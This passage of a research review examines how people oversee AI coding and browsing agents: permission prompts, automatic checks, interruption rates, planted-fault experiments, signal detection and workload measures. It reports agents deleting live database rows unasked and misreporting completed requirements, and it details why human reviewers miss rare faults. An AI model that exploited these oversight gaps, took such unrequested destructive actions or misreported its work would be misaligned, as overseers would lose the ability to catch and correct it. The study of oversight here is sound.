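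The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers whose own files are at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. But the command should have been easier to catch in the test, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the danger was plain to anyone who read the prompt. The 13.6% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often developers catch such commands in their own work. It is much better evidence that requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the request.

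Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, although an outside vendor recorded the answers. It commissioned the test and published it in an article announcing that an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most permission prompts by default on several of its plans. The article also promotes the change as a way to run longer tasks and produce more code with the models Anthropic sells. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands.

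Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Some serious harm therefore gets past human approval, but users chose which mode to work in, so the difference between the two groups may have little to do with the quality of review.

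*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, who relies on the automatic check for ordinary work but verifies each action by hand when a session touches live systems. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work in which a mistake does serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

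### From approving to interrupting

An overseer can also let an agent run and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined both styles of oversight in Claude Code's logs. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. At four turns per session, that is a rise from one interruption every five sessions to about one every three.

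Experienced users would look less involved than beginners if measured by approvals, but more involved if measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in strategy: beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users monitor the agent and redirect it. It concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring human approval of every action.

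This is a reasonable explanation, but the logs don't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Interruptions would probably rise even if people watched no more closely than before, because someone who has turned off approvals has fewer other ways to stop the agent. The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

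Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the requirements had changed. A rise in interruptions could therefore come from impatience or a change of mind.

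The agent can also start an exchange. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased with complexity faster than people's interruptions did. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. A count of human interruptions would leave out the work of answering these questions.

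Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that people intervened less because the agent needed less help, although Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

Product changes can suddenly alter such counts. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than under the previous default. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its own automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. People using these modes answer fewer requests but still have to check the finished work. Approval rates from before and after such a change also aren't comparable, because the automatic check settles most of the easy cases.

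### Hours spent managing agents

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. By August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. That figure measures how idle the agents were, not how busy the people were. In the invoicing example, the agent was waiting while the developer read its six files, but also during the six minutes before she noticed it had finished. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters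 to the business.

The study also tracked "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that make their activity visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein reports that infrastructure had the highest share of any group, at 29%. These percentages show a clear shift towards managing agents, but converting them into shares of the working week would require knowing how long each session occupied a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though part of the increase came from the company's growth.

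Even total hours of use are a poor measure of attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. An hour with four agents running could take anywhere from a few minutes of his attention to the full hour.

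Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would take to read everything their agents write, assuming a speed of 250 words per minute. Hochstein lists the results for a week's output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week at that speed would see about 2% of the total, though nobody needs to read every intermediate step.

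Engineers therefore have to choose what to look at, and the agents' requests are a poor guide. One engineer in the study complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as they report emergencies.

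## Experiments with planted faults

Experimenters can measure the share of faults that overseers miss by planting faults and recording who catches them. This share can't be measured from the logs of deployed agents. Psychologists ran such experiments with cockpit automation long before anyone supervised a coding agent, and their terms for people's mistakes also apply when people approve an agent's work.

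### Errors of omission and commission

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

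Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes eight flights with 100 events in all. The aid did not announce six of the events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
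| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

A person makes an error of omission when she fails to notice or act on a fault because nothing prompted her to look. She makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong instruction or proposal from the system.

The students with the aid did better overall, so anyone measuring only total accuracy would have recommended it. They did not think it was infallible, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet all but one of them followed at least one of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

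Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire, and afterwards they said the message alone would not justify a shutdown.

An overseer who approves an agent's harmful request makes an error of commission, because she agrees to an action the agent proposed. If the developer with the invoicing software had never thought to check refunds, that would have been mainly an error of omission. The two overlap when an agent reports that faulty work is complete, since an overseer who accepts this false claim also overlooks the fault.

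The two kinds of error should be counted separately because they respond differently to remedies. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, displaying the word "Verify" and adding a second crew member made no reliable difference. Nothing reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. If these results carry over to agents, a warning label on a permission prompt would achieve little, and even people with good training might miss problems that the agent never mentions.

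### Measuring sensitivity

Gaube and colleagues apply signal detection theory to the monitoring of AI systems. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity from her general tendency to say yes or no. It uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which in the example of the two reviewers are h, the share of faulty work rejected, and f, the share of sound work rejected.

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

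The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the overseer's sensitivity. It is zero if she rejects faulty and sound work equally often. The second, c, is her criterion, or how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects something. A positive criterion means she leans towards approving.

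The two reviewers each approved 97% of 1,000 requests, 20 of which were harmful:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, h | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 12 ÷ 980 = 0.012 | 28 ÷ 980 = 0.029 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 + 2.25 ≈ 3.5 | −1.28 + 1.90 ≈ 0.6 |
| Criterion, c | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Reviewer B needs more convincing than Reviewer A to reject a request, but raises more false alarms because B's judgements are only weakly related to whether a request is harmful.

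People with equal sensitivity can also make very different mistakes. With a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, an overseer catches 84% of faults and rejects 16% of sound work. If her criterion rises to 1, she catches 50% of faults and rejects about 2% of sound work. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of AI-assisted decisions, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show when people change how much evidence they require. A new interface that raised the catch rate from 50% to 84% might only have made people more suspicious.

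Estimating d′ requires a fair amount of both sound and faulty work. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands yields no d′ because it lacks a false-alarm rate. Having few faults is also a problem, because it makes a hit rate of 100% more likely, and z is infinite at that rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard correction that replaces a perfect score with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of faults, so someone who catches two faults out of two gets a hit rate of 75%, and someone who catches 20 out of 20 gets 97.5%. With only one or two faults per person, researchers can describe the group but learn little about any individual.

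### Faulty code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the work of a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described approving commands and asking for fixes without thinking about the content. One reported caring only whether the end result worked. In the main experiment, 36 participants with at least basic knowledge of Python each used the agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up members' charges and refunds.

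The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could move on, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. For each participant, two of the six functions were correct. Two had a fault that made the checks fail, and a comment that explained the problem. The other two passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements.

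In the billing task, the silent defect was much like the one in the invoicing example: the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues combined messages, test runs and edits to reconstruct how far the checking got in each task:

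| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

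In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more checking than the experiment required, so most of them would look conscientious in a log of their activity. But in 29 of the 43 failures, nobody tested a specific risk. Some participants asked the agent to review its own code or write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise it adds activity to the log without adding an independent judgement.

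Participants mostly did not realise they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results after the first three tasks did not noticeably improve this. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People who generally gave high ratings were not reliably more thorough than people who gave low ones.

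Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The difference probably overstates the time needed to find a defect, because participants who found one also had to repair it. Still, as in the debate experiment, shorter sessions were not necessarily more efficient.

When participants resolved the defect, they spent 62.2% of the task not typing, compared with 42.5% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, though the recordings can't confirm this. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish success from failure. A keyboard-based counter of active time, like the one in Claude Code, would probably undercount the work people do without typing.

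Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across all the tasks, people who resolved the defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 who resolved one defect and missed the other, this pattern disappeared on one measure and reversed on another. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones either. Averages over a whole task could hide brief changes in attention, so these results don't rule out that better sensors or finer analysis could find a reliable marker.

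Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that overseers need to understand the work they oversee.

People also improved with practice. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. The share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, but the share with extra checking went from 92% to 91%, so counting checks would not have shown the improvement.

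A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and the functions differed in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and still found a difference, which they call suggestive. Over the whole session, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

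### Mistakes that the agent made itself

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes by an agent instead of inventing faults. The agent operates a web browser and is part of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. Magentic-UI displays a trace, a record of the agent's steps in text and screenshots, so that a person can check what the agent did. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

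One study had people run the agent on several tasks at once with the full trace available. Person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the incorrect pizza order, the participant believed text stating that the agent had added three items to the basket, although the browser showed two.

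Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter presentations of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
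|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible sequence can still contain a badly executed step, and the flowchart may have made such faults harder to see. The specification did best but took the longest. The comparison is loose because each presentation was tested on only three tasks, which differed from one presentation to the next.

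For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The results below use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two means in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples.

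| Measure | Original | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which fell from two to none. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these totals, rises from about 1.5 to 2.1, but that increase rests on only two judgements.

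The time saved is uncertain as well. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the time taken to find errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving. The interval for the effect on how confident people were when they missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and only just excludes zero. If the effects are real, the interface helped people find the same number of errors about 40 seconds sooner but also made them surer of the answers they had wrongly accepted. One possible cause of this extra confidence is the row of green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers made the ticks by hand to match the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a tick.

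Participants in the final study could also use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life.

### Why frequent faults flatter the overseer

Half the answers in Microsoft's final study were wrong, and four of the six functions in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were faulty. An overseer who finds faults that often has good reason to keep looking. Faults may be much rarer at work, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

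Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that was present either half the time or 1% of the time. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the target became rare. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's normal screening. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where the share was 50%.

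| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. So these cancers were visible to people who expected to see them. The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but argue that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real.

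Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare (a criterion shift of g = −1.80), while their sensitivity did not reliably change (g = 0.13). The shift tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker.

Such a shift can be rational. If an overseer wants only to be right as often as possible, her best criterion is

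c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of work that is faulty. Suppose that her d′ is 2. If half the work is faulty, her best criterion is 0 and she catches 84% of faults. If 2% is faulty, it is 1.95 and she catches 17%, with exactly the same ability to tell good work from bad. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly. At 2%, a miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm before a criterion of 0 became the best choice again. For a command that might delete a live database, that ratio is easy to believe, but an overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may not behave as if she believed it.

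Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern when people labelled data for AI systems. As the items they were looking for became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced both. In one condition with 10% prevalence, pooling did not reduce misses because individuals already missed more than half the targets, and a group does not correct an error that most of its members share.

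The rarity of each kind of fault also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer might likewise catch an agent's common mistakes but miss a rare one, such as copying a password into a public file.

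These results come mostly from searching pictures, which is different from reading code. The size of the effect also depends on the task. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which overseers seldom do. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people count more things as examples of the rare category. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct a response reduced their misses. That would help an overseer who can undo a change, but not one who has approved an irreversible command. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead, which being able to undo a change would not fix.

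Considering prevalence alone, the catch rates from experiments with agents are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. This makes the 39% in *Looks Fine to Me* more worrying, because participants missed most silent defects even though faults were common.

### Are planted faults too artificial?

In all these experiments, the researchers choose the faults, and their choice largely determines the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved nine of 12 defects in the billing task but only one of 12 in a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall rate of 39% would have been much higher if all six tasks had been like the billing task and much lower if they had been like the timetable task, so it can't be read as a general rate for programmers.

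Participants may also behave differently because they know they are in a study. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Such suspicion may account for part of the improvement in the second round. Another participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. These reactions have opposite effects on performance, and nobody knows which is stronger.

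Planting faults can change the skill being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a target in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target throughout the session made the students better at finding the other targets. When there were two possible targets, the students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. A programmer who keeps seeing planted arithmetic errors may therefore get better at spotting arithmetic errors but not security holes.

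An employer might welcome this side effect. Many countries require airport security to use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. But the evidence that such tests improve detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

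Experiments can avoid some of this artificiality. Evans and colleagues slowly added real cancers to radiologists' ordinary work, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists had agreed beforehand to take part. The researchers kept the planted cases out of official records and revealed one only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. A software company could similarly plant real mistakes made by its agents, if it could remove any that reviewers missed before they reached customers.

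Reviewers can miss most planted errors even when the task is close to their normal work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about equally badly on false statements and important omissions.

The objection matters less when researchers are comparing two methods of oversight. If both groups face the same faults, their catch rates can still show which method works better, even if the rates are unrealistic. The comparison can mislead if the faults suit one method. For instance, a list of the agent's assumptions will do well in an experiment where most of the planted faults are bad assumptions, but it may not help reviewers catch a miscalculated total.

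Waiting for real faults to come to light has its own problems, because many never do, and hindsight affects how people judge the rest. When radiologists review earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer, estimates of how many cancers their colleagues missed range from 10% to 35%. According to Evans and colleagues, the estimate depends partly on whether the reviewer has been told about the later diagnosis.

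## Ways of measuring mental workload

A catch rate shows how many faults an overseer found, but not how hard she worked to find them. Researchers measure that effort in three main ways. They ask people how demanding the work was, give them a small second task to see how much attention they have left for it, or record signals from the body. Many of these methods come from research on pilots and drivers.

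### The NASA Task Load Index

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland of NASA published in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and deciding the task required.
- Physical demand: how much bodily exertion it required.
- Temporal demand: how hurried the pace felt.
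- Performance: how successful she thinks she was, where 0 means perfect and 100 means failure.
- Effort: how hard she had to work to perform that well.
- Frustration: how discouraged, irritated or stressed she felt.

In the original version, she also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it. The "raw" version leaves out this step and gives all six scales equal weight. The developer with the invoicing software might fill in the questionnaire like this:

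| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Performance | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 895 |

Her raw score is 270 ÷ 6 = 45, and her weighted score is 895 ÷ 15, or about 60. The raw score is lower mainly because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts as much as mental demand. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers now use raw scores because the weighting takes time and has no clear benefit. But a raw average can hide the part of workload that matters most in oversight. If a new interface raised the developer's mental demand by 12 points and changed nothing else, her raw score would rise by only two points.

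People who give a high rating on one of the six scales tend to give high ratings on the others, which Hart took as a sign that all six measure aspects of the same thing. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites research suggesting that a single rating would estimate workload well. If so, the six scales may add little to a study that needs only an overall figure, and researchers should be cautious about using them to identify exactly what made a task hard.

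The performance scale is a particular problem in studies of oversight because it records how well people think they did. The overconfident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would probably have rated their performance as good, which lowers the workload score. A method could therefore appear less demanding simply because it hid faults from its users.

People also use the scales differently, and no score marks the point at which workload becomes too high. *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress* (2025) compared programmers' ratings of two tasks. Five rated the second task as more demanding, three rated it as less demanding, and two rated both about the same. Researchers usually deal with such differences by having each person rate several conditions.

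A single score from a small group is hard to interpret. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a tool for managing prompts in a code editor, reports an average raw score of 21 and concludes that the tool imposed only a light load. The 95% confidence interval for mental demand runs from about 15 to 45, which is from "medium" to well into "somewhat high" by the study's own labels.

Researchers often change the standard workload questionnaire. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), which tested a chat interface designed to reduce fatigue, used seven-point scales and asked how demanding the interface was rather than the task. Its 12 participants rated the new interface 2.7 on average and the comparison interface 5.4. This difference is large within the study, but the scores can't be compared with those from the standard questionnaire.

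### When the ratings barely change

A study of code review by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, shows how hard it is to interpret ratings that barely differ. In August 2026, ten experienced researchers and developers decided what to do about two proposed software changes. They saw the same facts in three text layouts: fragments from the original sources, a ledger with cross-links, and the same ledger with an index of how the records were connected. Median ratings were 48.3, 47.1 and 47.9 for mental demand, and 44.6, 42.9 and 43.3 for effort.

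The scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real difference. The third layout contained more than twice as much material as the first, so it could have taken more effort to read. But the three layouts may also have been about equally demanding, because participants had to reason about the same five short records in each case whichever layout they saw. Their decisions were also close to perfect, with 18, 20 and 20 of 20 answers fully correct. The two answers that were not fully correct came from one person who had misunderstood a label.

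Participants had also used a graphical version of the system on their own projects for three days. All ten agreed that it made evidence easier to judge, but all ten were neutral on whether it took less mental effort than their usual tool. In explaining their answers, they weighed easier access to context against the work of maintaining records. A neutral rating can therefore result when a tool reduces one kind of effort and adds about as much of another, and an overall workload score would miss both changes.

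Adding a condition that should be harder would help show whether the scale is insensitive or the conditions really don't differ. Kuo and colleagues did this with people buying items from mock shopping websites. On some sites, item names appeared only when the cursor was over them, and sizes were given as numbers that shoppers had to look up in a separate guide. The average raw NASA-TLX score rose from about 20 to 33. NASA-TLX can therefore detect a difference in computer work if it is large enough and the study has enough people, as this one did with 54. Wang and colleagues compared three layouts of the same facts with ten people, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

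### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

Researchers can measure workload as people work by giving them a second task alongside the main one, so the result doesn't depend on what they remember. This method assumes that attention is limited, so a more demanding main task leaves less for the second. For example, researchers might ask someone to press a button whenever she feels a vibration. If she responds more slowly than usual, the main task is probably taking up more of her attention.

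*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 20 computer science students. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button worn on the thumb in response. Each student studied six pieces of Java code, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot available. After each piece, they took a four-question quiz without the chatbot, then filled in NASA-TLX.

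Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. For someone who normally takes 400 milliseconds, that is a delay of about 45 milliseconds. They also missed about 7% of the vibrations with AI, compared with about 3% without it. The slowdown was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. Quiz scores were nearly identical, at 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, and the workload ratings did not differ significantly.

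White and colleagues conclude that managing the chatbot was extra work on top of understanding the code. Some students described checking its explanations against their own reading. Students who had used AI responded more slowly during the quiz, which suggests that they understood the code less well and so had to work harder to answer the questions. A questionnaire at the end could not have separated the workload of the reading from that of the quiz.

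White and colleagues also conclude that the students did not notice the extra load, but the evidence for this is weaker. The analysis included 8,048 button presses and only about 120 questionnaires, so it could detect much smaller differences in response time than in ratings. Students may have noticed some of the extra work even though their ratings did not differ significantly. The extra load may also have been harmless. White and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect deeper engagement, which the quiz was too easy to reveal.

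Responding to the vibrations is extra work, so it can increase the load researchers are trying to measure. The two tasks can also conflict physically. Students typed only when they were using the chatbot, and typing made it harder to press the button. White and colleagues therefore removed the responses recorded while students were typing. Including them would have raised the apparent effect of AI from 11.2% to 13.5%.

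In a study of overseers, it would also be hard to tell which work had slowed the responses. The developer was writing a report for her manager while the invoicing agent was running, so the report, rather than overseeing the agent, might explain slow responses during those minutes. Researchers would need to record what she was doing, and perhaps add a comparison period in which she worked on the report with no agent running.

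### Signals from the body

Mental effort also causes small physical changes. People's pupils widen slightly, and the intervals between their heartbeats tend to vary less. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp. When mental workload rises, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to get stronger, while alpha waves, which are faster, tend to get weaker. Some researchers therefore use the ratio of theta to alpha as a measure of workload.

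Pupil size, heart rhythm and EEG can be recorded continuously, without making people stop to answer a question. But each is also affected by things other than workload. Pupils react much more strongly to light than to thinking, so an overseer's pupils will shrink when her screen switches from a dark code editor to a bright web page, whatever her workload. Breathing, posture and stress all affect the heart's rhythm, and blinks and tense muscles disturb EEG recordings.

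In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity, gaze, skin conductance and heart rhythm while students in Italy and Denmark programmed with and without AI. With AI, the students' theta/alpha ratio was lower during the first task and they blinked more often during the second. Burelli and colleagues interpret both differences as signs of reduced engagement, because the AI was doing some of the coding. Skin conductance and heart rhythm did not distinguish the two conditions. Each difference appeared in only one task, so the evidence for a general effect is modest.

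This result seems to contradict White and colleagues' finding that AI increased the load, but the tasks were different. The students in Italy and Denmark were writing code, and AI could do part of that for them, whereas White's students were trying to understand code and the chatbot gave them more text to read. Overseeing AI agents involves a lot of reading and checking, so in this respect it is closer to what White's students did.

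Kuo and colleagues report no consensus in the literature on which bodily signals are most reliable, and they note that the equipment is not widely available. Burelli and colleagues review earlier work on programmers and are more optimistic about simple sensors. In one of the studies they describe, professional developers wore a wristband on a normal working day, and their ratings of cognitive load rose with skin conductance and skin temperature. This shows only that the wristband agreed with the ratings to some extent, not that it can detect load that people fail to notice. The null gaze and heart results in *Looks Fine to Me* are another reason not to use these signals as a substitute for measuring missed faults.

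### When effort and performance move apart

Workload ratings and performance often don't move together, so researchers can't simply measure whichever is easier. Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens called this dissociation and explained in 1988 why it happens. On their account, ratings depend heavily on how much effort people invest and how many things they have to keep in mind at once. Performance also depends on whether the tasks compete for the same mental resources. Someone who tries harder may therefore do better and report a higher workload. Two easy jobs done together can also feel more demanding than one difficult job, even if the person performs worse on the difficult one.

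Studies of programmers show that workload and performance can diverge in several ways. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which developers who knew that code came from a language model checked it better but had a higher workload. An organisation that chose the review process its developers found easiest would therefore have chosen the one with worse performance.

In the field study reported in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers rated tasks involving AI as more demanding and more productive than tasks without it. When the work was mainly development, they rated the AI tasks as more demanding but no more productive. The developers decided when to use AI and may have used it on harder tasks, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the extra load.

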